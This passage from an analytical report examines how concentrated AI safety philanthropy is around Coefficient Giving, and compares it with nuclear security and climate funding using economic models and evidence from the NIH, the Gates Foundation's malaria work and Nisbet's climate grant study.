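The public database is too incomplete to show which of these readings is correct. Manifund counted only $287 million listed there for the two funds in 2026, but Coefficient Giving reports committing $352 million to AI work in August alone. Missing grants include $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation, and more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research.

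The other funders' numbers are weaker still. Four of the largest are targets or estimates:

| Funder | Bulletin's 2026 figure | More cautious figure | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | $250 million | $130 million | Grants it was finalising in June, with no list published since |
| Longview | $200 million | $75 million | Its 2025 giving to all causes; the $200 million target was on a page it has removed |
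| Macroscopic | $100 million | $30 million | Its 2025 level; "up to $100m" also covers other causes |
| Astralis | $100 million | $60 million | Money it had mobilised by August |

Under the cautious figures, the other funders give $497 million and Coefficient's share is 67%, slightly lower than in 2025. Some of these funders will surely exceed the cautious figures, and Longview has said it expects to. But most of the apparent fall from 72% to 54% comes from money not yet confirmed in any public record.

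It is also unclear what the OpenAI Foundation's row should include. Its "AI resilience" programme includes defence against biological threats and AI's effects on young people, and some AI safety groups may not want money from a stake in an AI company. Without that row, Coefficient's 2026 share is 62%.

### Counting donors instead of grantmakers

Counting by donor means adding Moskovitz's other gifts to what he gives through Coefficient. In 2026 he gave $29 million through SFF's main round and, according to Lightcone Commons' launch post, about $5 million through Lightcone Commons' first round. If all of Coefficient's $1 billion comes from Good Ventures, as Muehlhauser expects, Moskovitz and Tuna account for $1,034 million, or 56% of the field, and the Herfindahl index rises from 3,300 to about 3,500.

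The donors' share in 2026 is two percentage points larger than the grantmaker's, but this difference is small compared with the uncertainty in the total.

The result for 2025 probably goes the other way. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* names Jaan Tallinn as that round's only funder, so the round included no Moskovitz money to add. Donors other than Good Ventures supplied about a fifth of Coefficient Giving's grants across all causes. If they also supplied a fifth of its AI grants, Good Ventures provided 58% of the field's funding. Coefficient doesn't break down the outside money by cause, so the true figure could be well above or below that.

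A complete count by donor isn't possible because most of the donors behind Longview, Astralis and AISTOF are anonymous. Counting by adviser would be harder still. Coefficient Giving was already advising more than 20 individual donors on AI safety in October 2025, according to its *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025).

Decisions within Coefficient, however, are less centralised than its single row suggests. Its technical safety team gave $157 million in 2025 and its governance team directed over $140 million, so each was more than twice the size of Longview. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. If those two teams and the rest of Coefficient's AI work were counted as three separate funders, the 2025 index would be about 2,000 instead of 5,400. That count overstates their independence, because they share a main donor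 and senior leadership, but a researcher whom one team turns down may still have a chance with another.

### Companies, governments and computing

These shares cover only philanthropic funding. Coefficient's share would be smaller if the definition of the field also included safety teams at AI companies, government institutes and donated computing.

Computing is the easiest to add. In October 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia promised computing worth $250 million over five years for British research on the safety and security of AI agents. Counting one year of this, $50 million, lowers Coefficient's 2026 share from 54% to 53%. Counting all $250 million in 2026, as Coefficient's database does with multi-year grants, lowers it to 48%.

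Government money is harder to separate from the rest. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project is a pooled fund of over £27 million, but its backers include AISTOF and Schmidt Sciences, which are already in the table. Even if all of it were new money for 2026, Coefficient's share would fall by only about a percentage point. A full count would also have to include the salaries of researchers employed by government institutes.

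Company safety teams could make the largest difference, though companies rarely publish what they spend on them. Coefficient's chief executive writes that some people it tries to hire could earn millions of dollars a year working on safety at a big AI company. As an illustration, employing 500 such people at $1 million each would cost companies $500 million.

| Spending added to the bulletin's total | Coefficient's 2025 share | Coefficient's 2026 share |
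|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 54% |
| $500 million | 38% | 43% |
| $1 billion | 26% | 35% |

Whether to count company salaries as AI safety funding depends on whether the question is about researchers or nonprofits. A researcher who loses a grant may be able to take a job at a company, so a salary is a real alternative. A nonprofit that wants to audit the same company still has to find a grant.

### How much grantees depend on Coefficient

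According to Coefficient Giving, many of its leading grantees want less than half of their money to come from any single source. This can work like a matching scheme, because each extra dollar from another donor lets the grantee accept about one more from Good Ventures.

Most of Coefficient's money probably went to organisations that did not meet this target. To meet it, a grantee must get more from other sources than from Coefficient. The other funders in the table gave $157 million in 2025, so they could have matched at most $157 million of Coefficient's $409 million. The remaining $252 million, or 62%, must have gone to grantees that got at least half their funding from Coefficient, unless they had substantial income from outside the table. Some do receive gifts from individuals or earn fees, so the real proportion may be lower.

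FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, illustrates how hard it can be to diversify funding. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) announces commitments made in 2025 and names Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and SFF among the principal supporters. But Longterm Wiki (2026), a site that copies public grant records, lists a single award of $28.7 million over three years from Coefficient to FAR.AI in September 2025. If the announced total includes this award, Coefficient may account for as much as 96% of the commitments. The share would be lower if the total was well above $30 million, and it is a share of one year's commitments, not of FAR.AI's annual income.

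BlueDot Impact looks less dependent on Coefficient. Its chief executive said in September 2026 that it had raised $71 million in total, of which Coefficient's 2025 grant was 36%. Coefficient's actual share is higher, because it has since given BlueDot another grant, of unknown size, to take over a programme for people changing careers.

For other large grantees, grant amounts are available but budgets to compare them with are not. Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress, is getting $68 million over three years, more than twice what Coefficient gave it over the previous four years. Resolution is so new that its $160 million grant probably pays for nearly everything it does.

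These grants are unusually large, and most are ones that Coefficient or the recipients chose to publicise, so they provide little information about the hundreds of smaller grantees. Other funders would find them difficult to replace. FAR.AI's award comes to about $9.6 million a year, while grants in SFF's 2026 main round averaged $550,000. When a reader asked why good organisations still had funding gaps, Muehlhauser said one reason was that some were trying to diversify their funding, and money from other funders was scarcer than Coefficient's.

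Few of the alternative funders take general applications. The six that Manifund marks as doing so expect to give a combined $142 million in 2026, under 8% of the total. Most of the others find grantees through their own research or contacts, so an organisation that lost Coefficient's support would often have to wait for another funder to approach it.

### The three fields compared

Coefficient was well ahead before 2025 too. It committed $168 million to AI work in 2024, four times the $41 million that SFF gave. However, it also estimated that climate philanthropy was about 20 times larger than AI safety philanthropy. Climate received $9–15 billion in 2023, so by that ratio AI safety would have received $450–750 million in 2024, and Coefficient's share would have been 22–37%. Coefficient did not list funders with its estimate, and it is hard to see who could have given the rest. It more likely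 used a broader definition of AI safety.

Coefficient expects to more than double its grants in 2026, but its share of AI safety funding may still fall because several new funders are entering the field at once. Hewlett's share of climate funding also fell as that field grew, while MacArthur came to provide a larger share of nuclear security funding because other funders left.

The table covers only private giving, but the counts differ too much for small gaps between percentages to be meaningful. The worldwide climate row is based on the assumption that Hewlett was spending $120 million a year.

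| Field | Largest funder's share | Years | What is counted | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear security | MacArthur, about 33–45% | Late 2010s | Foundation grants for nuclear work | Fair; sources disagree about the field's total |
| Climate, United States | Hewlett, 13–33% | 2011–2015 | Grants by 19 prominent foundations | Fair for direct grants, poor for money passed through regranters |
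| Climate, worldwide | Hewlett, about 1–3% | 2023 | Totals from $4 billion to $15 billion | Poor; Hewlett's yearly spending is an assumption |
| AI safety | Coefficient, 67–76% | 2025 | Grants by eight funders | Fair; some small funders are missing |
| AI safety | Coefficient, 50–67% | 2026 | Expected grants by 13 funders | Poor; many figures are targets |

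## What economic models predict and what other fields show

Economists have reasons to expect both harm and benefits from a dominant funder. Nuclear security, climate and AI safety offer no clean test of either expectation, so the best evidence comes from other fields, mainly biomedical research, where the records are much better.

### The case against a dominant funder

A monopsony is a market with one buyer. The usual example is a town with a single large employer. Workers who can't move away have to accept its wages, which are lower than they would be if a second employer competed for them. The employer also hires fewer people than two competing employers would, because attracting one more worker means raising everyone's pay.

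A foundation doesn't profit from paying grantees less, so its equivalent of low wages is strict terms, such as a prescribed topic, heavy reporting or short project grants. It can set stricter terms when a grantee would lose more by refusing. Suppose a foundation offers an institute $1 million to study a topic that the institute's staff consider unimportant. Refusing costs the institute $200,000 if a second funder would pay $800,000 for the topic the staff prefer, and the full $1 million if there is no second funder. The foundation doesn't have to threaten anyone, and it may never learn that the staff disagreed. Monopsony theory's other prediction, that a sole buyer buys too little, fits poorly with a foundation that is trying to give away more each year.

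Pfeffer and Salancik's resource dependence theory leads to a similar conclusion without assuming a market. A dependent organisation can comply with its funder's wishes or try to become less dependent, for instance by finding other income or merging with a rival. ChiaKo Hung and Mark Hager, who study nonprofit finance, agree that extra income sources can bring autonomy. But in their Nonprofit Quarterly article *Is Diversification of Revenue Good for Nonprofit Financial Health*, they leave open whether answering to many funders is better than answering to one.

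Funders can also depend on grantees. A funder with a large budget needs organisations that can spend it well, and Coefficient Giving has had to recruit founders for many of its best grants. An established AI safety group may therefore have more bargaining power than its accounts suggest, though a new group with no track record has very little.

Lewars's July 2026 essay is the fullest recent case against concentration, although he has a declared interest in the question. He would prefer a 2027 with two Coefficients of the present size to one with a single Coefficient twice as big, partly because one programme officer's uncertain judgement can decide whether a grantee survives. He also thinks a funder that assesses $100 million grants is rarely suited to $100,000 ones, which need faster decisions, and he says small charities face long delays at GiveWell when they may be running out of money.

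Lewars's argument about blind spots is the hardest to dismiss, because it doesn't require anyone to behave badly. If a funder with 70% of a field's money overlooks a topic, only the other 30% is available for it. If ten equal funders each overlook a different topic, 90% of the money is still available for each topic. Lewars adds that smaller organisations usually follow the dominant funder's assessments, so they would tend to overlook the same topics. A large funder can ask its own staff to argue against each other, but he expects, without offering data, that the same people would disagree more usefully if they worked for separate organisations.

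Lewars also calls a dominant funder a single point of failure. His example is the foundation linked to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. He writes that its collapse in 2022 did great damage, although it supplied a fairly small share of the funding in the fields he covers.

Spreading a field's funding across more funders replaces a rare, large loss with smaller, more frequent ones. Suppose each funder has a 5% chance of failing in any year, independently of the others. A field that gets 70% of its money from one funder has a 5% chance each year of losing that 70%. If ten funders supply the same money in equal parts, the average loss is unchanged, but the chance of losing the whole 70% in one year is practically zero, and the chance that at least one funder fails is about 40%.

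Having several funders protects a field only if they are unlikely to cut their giving at the same time. Lewars expects much of the new money, perhaps $37 billion or more, to come from people whose wealth is tied to AI companies. Fifteen foundations with shares in the same company would look diverse in the grant records, but a fall in its share price could shrink the assets of all fifteen.

### The case for one

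A dominant funder has more reason than a small one to pay for things that benefit a whole field, such as training programmes, datasets and conferences. Suppose a training programme costs $2 million and makes all the work in a $100 million field 3% more effective, a benefit worth $3 million. A funder that supplies 70% of the money gets $2.1 million of that through its own grants, so the programme is worth paying for even if the funder cares only about its own grantees. A funder that supplies 10% gets $300,000, too little to justify paying for the whole programme. Ten funders of that size could split the bill, but each would do better if the other nine paid. The argument is weaker for funders that care about the results of the whole field, because each would count the full $3 million, whatever its share.

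A single large funder also avoids some waste. Lewars accepts that two grantmakers sometimes make large grants to the same organisation when one would have been enough. Each funder can also hold back because it expects the other to pay. A funder that supplies most of a field's money knows most of the budgets and can promise an institute several years of income without wondering whether anyone else will contribute.

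Expertise may be the most valuable advantage. Lewars concedes that Coefficient and GiveWell can probably spend money better today than a new foundation could. *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science* (Bertolotti, Myers and Tham, 2025) fits a model to a nationally representative survey of researchers and finds that a small number are far more productive than the rest. In its simulations, allocating the existing research budget more efficiently could be worth billions of dollars. If policy researchers vary as much, a grantmaker that can recognise the best ones is very valuable. That doesn't mean it should control most of the money, because other people would first have to recognise the best grantmaker.

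Warren Buffett chose concentration in 2006, when he pledged most of his giving to the Gates Foundation instead of building his own foundation. The Gates Foundation received far more money with no extra overhead. Lewars thinks a second foundation of similar size would have been better, and notes that Buffett has since excluded the Gates Foundation from his bequests.

### The unilateralist's curse

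Adding independent funders can also make harmful projects more likely to go ahead. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this problem the unilateralist's curse. It arises when several people can each take an action that affects everyone, and each has to estimate whether it would do good. If any of them can act alone, the most optimistic person decides for the whole group, and a larger group is more likely to include someone who badly overestimates the benefit. This can happen even if nobody is careless or selfish. In grantmaking, a project that nine funders reject still goes ahead if a tenth pays for it.

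In a simple model, having more independent funders makes both good and harmful projects more likely to go ahead. Each funder backs a good project with probability 0.5 and a harmful one with probability 0.1, and a project goes ahead if at least one funder backs it. With three funders, the chance that all of them reject a good project is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%, so the chance that it goes ahead is 87.5%. The chance that all three reject a harmful project is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 72.9%, which leaves a 27.1% chance that it goes ahead.

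| Independent funders | Good project goes ahead | Harmful project goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10% |
| 2 | 75% | 19% |
| 3 | 87.5% | 27.1% |
| 4 | 93.8% | 34.4% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 65.1% |
| 15 | over 99.9% | 79.4% |

The second funder raises a good project's chance of being funded by 25 percentage points and a harmful one's by 9. The fourth raises the harmful project's chance slightly more than the good one's, and funders after that mostly add risk.

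Whether three funders are better than one depends on how much damage a harmful project can do. If good and harmful proposals are equally common, three are better as long as a harmful project does less than about 2.2 times as much harm as a good project does good. If good proposals are ten times as common, the limit is about 22 times. Most think-tank reports can do far less harm than that, but a project that wrecked an arms control negotiation or helped someone build a dangerous AI system might well do more.

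All of this assumes that the funders think independently. If three funders always reach the same verdict, they back 50% of good projects and 10% of harmful ones, just as one funder would. If they reach a shared verdict on half of all proposals and judge the rest independently, the figures rise to about 69% and 19%, which is half the increase that three fully independent funders would produce. The number of funders is therefore a poor guide to the number of independent opinions, particularly if new foundations hire from the same small group of people or follow the same adviser. Lewars acknowledges the hiring problem but thinks there is plenty of talent elsewhere, including among some 260,000 aid professionals who recently lost their jobs. Their experience is more relevant to global health than to AI safety.

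He also takes the curse seriously, especially in AI safety. He argues that a few large funders who compare notes are hardly acting alone, whereas a single dominant funder has no equal to talk it out of a mistake. He expects there to be fewer than fifteen large funders. His argument depends heavily on their comparing notes, because in the model fifteen funders who ignore each other let a harmful project through 79% of the time.

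Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg suggest that people in this position should sometimes defer to the group. If three funders paid only for projects that at least two of them supported, they would back 50% of good projects and 2.8% of harmful ones. The single funder would back the same share of good projects but a much larger share of harmful ones. However, one foundation could get the same result as the three funders by having three independent reviewers vote under the same rule. The result depends on the number of independent judgements and the rule for combining them, and a foundation can change both without giving up any of its money.

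The model has no budget limits, so three funders support more projects in total than one. If the total were fixed, they would have to drop some projects to make room for others. They would also often choose the same projects, since half of all good projects would appeal to at least two of the three.

### What it costs to change a scientist's topic

A funder can shape a field's agenda by persuading researchers to change subject. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) measured how much money this takes among scientists who apply to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest single funder of biomedical research. Scientists usually propose their own topics, but in some competitions the NIH sets aside roughly $2–3 million for a narrow subject, such as treatments for opioid abuse or brain tumours in children. Myers compared the text of each call for applications with scientists'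 earlier publications and looked at who chose to apply.

Getting scientists to change research direction turned out to be expensive. *Scientist led or mission oriented* (Myers, 2019), an earlier summary of the research, estimates that a scientist would need to expect about $4 million to change direction by 30%. Changes of that size are common in the data, but $4 million is much more than the NIH awards through any of its usual grants. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) adds that a competition's budget affected who applied much less than the similarity between the call and a scientist's past work did.

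The "changes" in the study are often small. In the online appendix, Myers gives the example of a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. Likely next projects include a dengue vaccine trial in monkeys and a DNA vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV. Scientists would want about four times as much expected funding to choose an average next project over one that was one standard deviation closer to their earlier work.

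Myers also tested how winning a grant affected scientists. He compared applicants whose proposals were of equal quality but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated limits on NIH budgets. Winners published more, and their papers were closer to the subject of the competition, but both effects faded after four to five years. Still, according to Myers, the targeted competitions attracted more productive scientists, which may have more than made up for the extra cost.

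A dominant funder can probably redirect policy researchers for much less than the $4 million figure. A biomedical laboratory may own single pieces of equipment that cost over $100,000, while an analyst who moves from missile defence to AI policy mostly needs time to read and meet people. NIH applicants could also ignore a targeted call and propose their own topic in an open competition, but an analyst whose salary depends on one foundation may not have that choice.

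The importance of past work is more likely to carry over. A funder that wants more research on a topic will usually find it easier to pay people who already care about it, or to train newcomers, than to persuade specialists in other topics to switch. If a field's publications shift after a funder announces a priority, perspective filtering is therefore a more likely explanation than many researchers changing their minds.

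### Fields after the death of a leading scientist

Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, studied the dominance of leading scientists in their subfields. They identified 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research, and compared 3,076 narrow subfields in which these scientists had worked with 31,142 similar subfields whose leading scientists were still alive.

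After a death, the scientist's former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers relative to the comparison group. Everyone else published 8.6% more, and within five years this increase had made up for the collaborators' decline. The extra papers came mainly from people who had published little or nothing in the subfield before. Outsiders' output of papers in the most-cited 1% rose by about 38%, while their output of rarely cited papers didn't rise. The newcomers worked on the subfield's usual problems but drew on research from outside it, and they rarely overturned what was already known.

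Unlike a dominant funder, the scientists who died had almost no direct control over money. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 sat on an NIH funding panel and three edited journals. The study therefore doesn't show that newcomers with better ideas are waiting to enter AI safety or nuclear policy. Azoulay and colleagues think that outsiders didn't want to challenge a famous figure. If so, a field can lose variety without any pressure from a funder, and adding funders would do little for a field whose members all defer to the same few thinkers.

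Control of funding may matter more after a leading scientist dies. In subfields that had lost one of the more highly cited scientists, outsiders' papers rose by about 14% if few or none of the scientist's collaborators had recently sat on funding panels. If more of them had, there was no measurable rise. The increase was also larger where the collaborators held a smaller share of NIH funding (19%) than where they held a larger share (9%). These are only correlations, and the differences are imprecisely estimated, but they fit the idea that a close-knit group can keep newcomers out if its members help decide who gets grants.

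The NIH is close to a dominant funder in this setting, since researchers rely on it for most of their funding. Outsiders still got in, and the number of NIH grants behind their papers rose by about 12%. One likely reason is that the NIH divides its decisions among many panels of scientists, so the same people don't judge every application. The study doesn't compare these results with a field that has many funders, so it can't rule out that the NIH's size did some harm.

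Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results even to other sciences, because life scientists mostly work in small, separate subfields. Policy fields differ further because they have no equivalent of the most-cited 1%, and a nuclear policy paper may matter because a few officials read it.

### Do several income sources make a nonprofit safer?

Studies conflict on whether nonprofits are better off with several sources of income. Hung and Hager, who pooled the results of earlier studies in a 2019 meta-analysis, explain in Nonprofit Quarterly that diversification improved financial health in some studies, made no difference in others, and did harm in others. The results differ partly because researchers measured financial health in different ways, including growth, volatility, assets and survival.

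Diversification has drawbacks that could explain the bad results. Each new source needs staff time, skills and administration, and income from one source can reduce income from another. Hung and Hager give the example of a museum visitor who buys a book in the gift shop and then ignores an appeal for donations because he feels he has already contributed. The museum makes $15 on the book but loses the $150 he would otherwise have given.

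*Revenue composition and financial health of nonprofit humanitarian and emergency health services* uses 2003–2020 tax returns from 11,335 American organisations and finds that more varied income made their finances worse. Emergency organisations may be unusual, but the result is a reason not to assume that diversification is safe.

This research is of little use for understanding dominant funders, because most of it counts types of income rather than donors. It also measures financial health, not independence. A think tank with one loyal foundation could have excellent finances and still be afraid to publish anything the foundation dislikes. The finding about costs does apply to policy groups, and it matters most for small ones. At an institute with five staff, applications and reports for five funders could easily be a full-time job for one person.

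### The Gates Foundation and malaria research

The closest parallel to the three fields is malaria research, where the Gates Foundation became a very large funder within a few years. Between 2000 and early 2008 it spent about $1.2 billion on malaria research, according to The Pharma Letter's *Dispute over Gates Foundation control of malaria drug R&D* (2008). That is roughly $150 million a year. The same article gives an average of $84 million a year for the 1990s, presumably from all funders, since the foundation took its present form only in 2000.

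Arata Kochi, the malaria chief of the World Health Organization (WHO), raised concerns about the Gates Foundation's influence in a memo to the agency's director general, Margaret Chan, which the New York Times reported (McNeil 2008, *Gates Foundation's Influence Criticized*). Kochi accepted that the foundation's money was crucial, but wrote that many leading malaria scientists were now "locked up in a 'cartel'" because their funding was linked to that of others in the group. He thought this gave them a vested interest in defending each other's work, which made independent reviews of the evidence hard to get. He also feared that the foundation would take over the WHO's role in setting policy.

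Kochi's complaint describes a mechanism that is missing from the simpler theories. Grantees in the memo worry about the funder, as they do in the monopsony example, but they also worry about each other, because a harsh review of a colleague's project could damage a programme that pays them both. This could happen in any small field where most qualified reviewers have the same funder, such as AI safety or nuclear policy.

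The memo is weak evidence that it did happen in malaria research. Kochi was well placed to know, but he was also defending his own agency's authority. He was apparently still collecting examples, since the memo went to the heads of health agencies with a request for similar experiences, according to Fierce Biotech's *Has the Gates Foundation created a malaria 'cartel'?* The foundation rejected his argument. The WHO said his views were not those of the agency as a whole, according to Women's Bioethics Blog's *Science* (2008).

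There is better evidence that the foundation affected the research agenda. In 2007 Bill and Melinda Gates called for the eradication of malaria. The foundation then put much of its effort into tools that suited this goal, according to KFF's *Seattle Times Examines How Gates Foundation's Goal To Eradicate Malaria Is Affecting*, a summary of the newspaper's report. One was a vaccine that would stop mosquitoes from passing on the disease but would not protect the vaccinated person from catching it. A researcher who mainly wanted to protect individual patients would probably have chosen a different vaccine. This does not show that the foundation chose badly, and without its money there might have been less research on either kind of vaccine.

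Some experts still dissented. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Elimination of Malaria May Not Be Feasible, Experts Warn* (2008), published within weeks of the leaked memo, reports that hardly any experts expected malaria to be gone in the next few decades. Kochi, one of the critics, accused the foundation of pressing scientists to follow its approach and thought the money would do more good if spent on things such as mosquito nets. But he worked for the WHO and did not need a research grant from the foundation, so his willingness to speak out is weak evidence of how free its grantees felt to do so.

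## What the largest funders paid for and left out

Grant lists are the most direct evidence of how funders shaped a field's agenda, because they show which subjects got money and which got none. A subject may be missing because a government or company paid for it, because nobody good applied, or because the funders were right to spend the money elsewhere, so its absence doesn't prove that foundations suppressed it.

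### Climate grants, 2011–2015

Nisbet's study of 19 foundations gives the fullest account of what climate money paid for, and it is the source of most of the American climate shares given earlier. It covers the eight foundations that had backed or followed the *Design to Win* plan, three other leading environmental funders (MacArthur, Ford and the Gordon and Betty Moore Foundation), and eight that did something unusual. The Park Foundation, for instance, opposed fracking for natural gas, and the Surdna Foundation supported local projects in poor and minority communities.

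For ten of the foundations, Nisbet searched grant databases for terms such as "solar", "nuclear", "coal" and "adaptation". For the rest, he took every relevant American grant from websites, annual reports or tax filings. He then gave each of the 2,502 grants one main focus, based on its description, the recipient's website and the foundation's account of the programme. A grant that served two purposes therefore counts under only one. He reports no check by a second coder.

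| Main focus | Grants ($ million) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Communication, media and mobilisation | 151.5 | 27% |
| Renewable energy and efficiency | 140.3 | 25% |
| Climate policy and adaptation | 91.4 | 16% |
| Farming, land use and ecosystems | 72.6 | 13% |
| Limiting fossil fuels | 69.4 | 12% |
| Transport | 21.0 | 4% |
| Other low-carbon energy | 10.5 | 2% |

Most of the money in the last row, $8.4 million, went to efforts to make natural gas cleaner and safer. Carbon capture, which traps carbon dioxide before it reaches the air, got $1.3 million, and energy research and innovation policy got less than $700,000. No grant promoted nuclear power, and the Park Foundation gave $175,000 to oppose it.

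The zero for nuclear power is probably not a search error, since "nuclear" was one of the search terms. But it only reflects how grants were described, and some of the money may have reached nuclear power's supporters under other headings. Nisbet names the Bipartisan Policy Center among the think tanks that argued for the neglected technologies, and the 19 foundations gave it $10.3 million.

The table also does not show a large change in what the funders supported. After Congress rejected the cap-and-trade bill that the *Design to Win* funders had backed, the 19 foundations spent only $1.4 million, or 0.3% of the total, on promoting or analysing carbon taxes and emissions trading. Some of the $10.3 million for unspecified climate policy may also have gone to carbon pricing, but even all of it would be a small share of the total. Nisbet describes the largest funders as still committed to their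 old plan. They were still committed to renewable energy, but they had largely stopped paying for work on carbon pricing, which had been the plan's main political goal.

### Two opposite complaints

Critics of climate philanthropy disagree about what the largest funders left out. Nisbet thinks they neglected technologies that many expert projections rely on. *Philanthropy, groupthink, and climate change* (Gunther, 2018) quotes him as saying that they had a "very strong, long-standing technology bias towards renewables and efficiency".

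Several other analysts, cited by Nisbet, argued after the 2010 defeat that foundations had paid for negotiations with industry and given the public only a minor supporting role. Gunther also lists the failure to build popular support among climate philanthropy's shortcomings. Other critics wanted more money for adaptation (preparing for a changed climate) and for poor and minority communities. Nisbet's earlier count of $368 million distributed by the *Design to Win* network between 2008 and 2011 found little money for any of these purposes.

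The funders' later grants partly met these demands. Adaptation projects and research got about $24 million in 2011–2015, or 4% of the total. Climate justice work got $16.2 million, and renewable energy and efficiency improvements for low-income housing got $25.2 million, which together made up 7%. Foundations also spent $23.3 million on mobilising the public about climate change, but more than three quarters of that went to the Nature Conservancy and the Partnership Project, neither of which is a grassroots group.

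Having several funders helped here. Kresge supplied more than half of the climate justice money and MacArthur about half of the housing money. The Rockefeller Brothers Fund was the main supporter of the activist group 350.org in the sample. Nisbet attributes much of the change to smaller funders whose strategies complemented or offset those of the largest. Before 2010, the field may also have been more varied than its critics claimed. Delfin and Tang's 2007 analysis of environmental grants, which Nisbet cites as a challenge to the critics, found that funders supported both centrist national organisations and local activists.

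But the 11 foundations outside the *Design to Win* group gave about $216 million, and none of it was for promoting nuclear power. Lewars's argument for more funders assumes that they will overlook different things, yet these 19 foundations all overlooked nuclear power, even though they included specialists in cities, coal, fracking and public opinion.

### Why nuclear power got nothing

Jonathan Pershing, who directed Hewlett's environment programme, responded to the study by saying that climate philanthropy had contributed to important progress. Rachel Pritzker and Ted Nordhaus include his reply in *A Bigger Tent*, published by Inside Philanthropy, and point to the Paris climate agreement, the decline of American coal and the falling price of solar panels and wind turbines. This is a reasonable defence of what the foundations paid for, but it doesn't explain why they left other work out.

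Pritzker and Nordhaus have long advocated nuclear power and have an interest in more money for it, since she runs a foundation that supports such work and he runs the Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that does it. Even so, they argue that critics overestimate the foundations' influence, and that the big environmental groups and their supporters set the agenda, which the foundations followed. In the 2017 financial year, the Natural Resources Defense Council got only 16% of its revenue from foundations and nearly 75% from members, other individual donors and bequests. For the Environmental Defense Fund, the shares were 28% and 68%.

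The figures make it hard to believe that a foundation could have forced either group to oppose or ignore nuclear power. But nearly all the foundation money was restricted to particular purposes, so funders could still influence which projects the two groups added. The figures are less informative about smaller organisations without many members.

Pritzker and Nordhaus say two habits of large foundations made the pattern stronger. American foundations have to give away a lot of money each year, and few environmental groups are big enough to absorb it. Some foundations also required staff to estimate how much greenhouse gas each grant would avoid. Research on a reactor that might open in twenty years scores much worse on that measure than a campaign to close a coal plant, even if the reactor would eventually matter more.

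A shortage of applicants also explains part of the gap. Pritzker and Nordhaus say that the organisations working on alternative approaches are few and modest in size, and that simply giving them more money would not change the overall mix much. These organisations could still find money elsewhere. Inside Philanthropy reports that the Nathan Cummings Foundation, which was outside the sample, gave millions to the Breakthrough Institute. The foundation also paid for Nisbet's study, though he states that his sponsors had no influence on it.

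Nuclear technology didn't depend on charity either. The MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024) notes that the US government and private companies continue to invest billions of dollars in it. A few million dollars from foundations would have had little effect on reactor development but could have had more on public debate, because environmentalists are unlikely to take advice about nuclear power from the companies selling it.

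It is harder to say whether the funders were right. Nisbet's *Climate Philanthropy and the Four Billion (Dollars, That Is)*, in Issues in Science and Technology, cites research concluding that the 99% fall in the cost of solar panels since the early 1990s would not have happened without the kind of market-stimulating policies that foundations had long supported. He adds that government research and Chinese overproduction also mattered. Renewable energy was clearly a good main choice, but funders could have made it without giving nothing to the alternatives. Spending $5 million on nuclear power would have used less than 1% of the money.

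Nisbet's data show perspective filtering on a large scale, by funders who mostly agreed with each other and with their biggest grantees. None of this is evidence of suppression. The data include only successful grants, so we cannot tell from them whether a group lost money for favouring nuclear power or dropped the subject to please a funder.

### Changes in climate funding since 2015

Several of these foundations have since widened the range of work they fund. Hewlett gave $850,000 to the Energy Innovation Reform Project for work on energy policies that could appeal to the centre-right, including carbon capture and advanced nuclear power. Its president, Larry Kramer, said that Hewlett was "spreading our bets". In 2018 MacArthur's president, Julia Stasch, and the head of Exelon, the largest American nuclear operator, announced that MacArthur would begin to support work on nuclear energy and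 carbon capture. Packard funded the think tank Third Way to promote government support for energy innovation, and ClimateWorks began to explore ways to remove carbon from the air.

These are examples rather than a new count, and the known sums are small. Hewlett's $850,000 is about 1% of what it gave in the five years Nisbet studied. In 2024 the MacArthur Foundation evaluation found that many environmental organisations and funders still opposed nuclear power, although young people and some environmental groups had begun to support it. Nuclear power has become easier to fund, but it still doesn't seem to be a major subject of climate philanthropy.

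### MacArthur's big bet

Nuclear security is a better field for studying a single funder's effect, because MacArthur changed its strategy just as the foundation was becoming dominant. In 2015 it introduced "big bets", a small number of ambitious programmes with time limits and midpoint reviews. Inside Philanthropy's *How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding* explains that the foundation wanted to narrow a sprawling set of priorities.

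MacArthur's nuclear program focused on weapons-usable material, meaning highly enriched uranium and plutonium. Every nuclear weapon requires at least one of them. MacArthur wanted all countries to stop producing the material and eliminate their stocks, and thought negotiations towards such an agreement could be possible by 2030. According to *2020 Evaluation & Learning Synthesis* (Gienapp, Chew and colleagues, 2020), the reasoning was that a worldwide agreement would become more likely if certain countries and regions secured and reduced their stocks. The plan looked well timed, since a series of summits between 2010 and 2016 had led many countries to reduce or give up their material.

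Donald Trump's election made the plan look much less realistic. In 2017 MacArthur's board shifted more money to protecting the existing system of arms control treaties and norms, which it hoped would be stable again by 2025. It kept the same five areas, including American policy, Iran and North Korea, and the global nuclear fuel cycle. It also stopped funding some work from its earlier programme, including projects on India-Pakistan security.

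MacArthur continued to give established organisations core support, but probably not from a budget separate from the strategy. Gienapp and colleagues count 228 grants to 88 organisations under the strategy between October 2014 and June 2020, worth $100.8 million. This is very close to Bender's count of all MacArthur's nuclear grants since 2015, so almost everything the foundation gave to the field must have been labelled as part of the strategy. The evaluators sorted the grants by subject, not by how freely recipients could spend them, so the amount of core support cannot be calculated. Toma describes MacArthur's grants as generally flexible, which suggests that it was substantial.

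A strategy that covers everything a funder does can look more focused than it was. For example, if MacArthur gave a think tank $500,000 of flexible money and recorded it under "Weapons Policy", the think tank may not have changed its work.

### What the evaluations found

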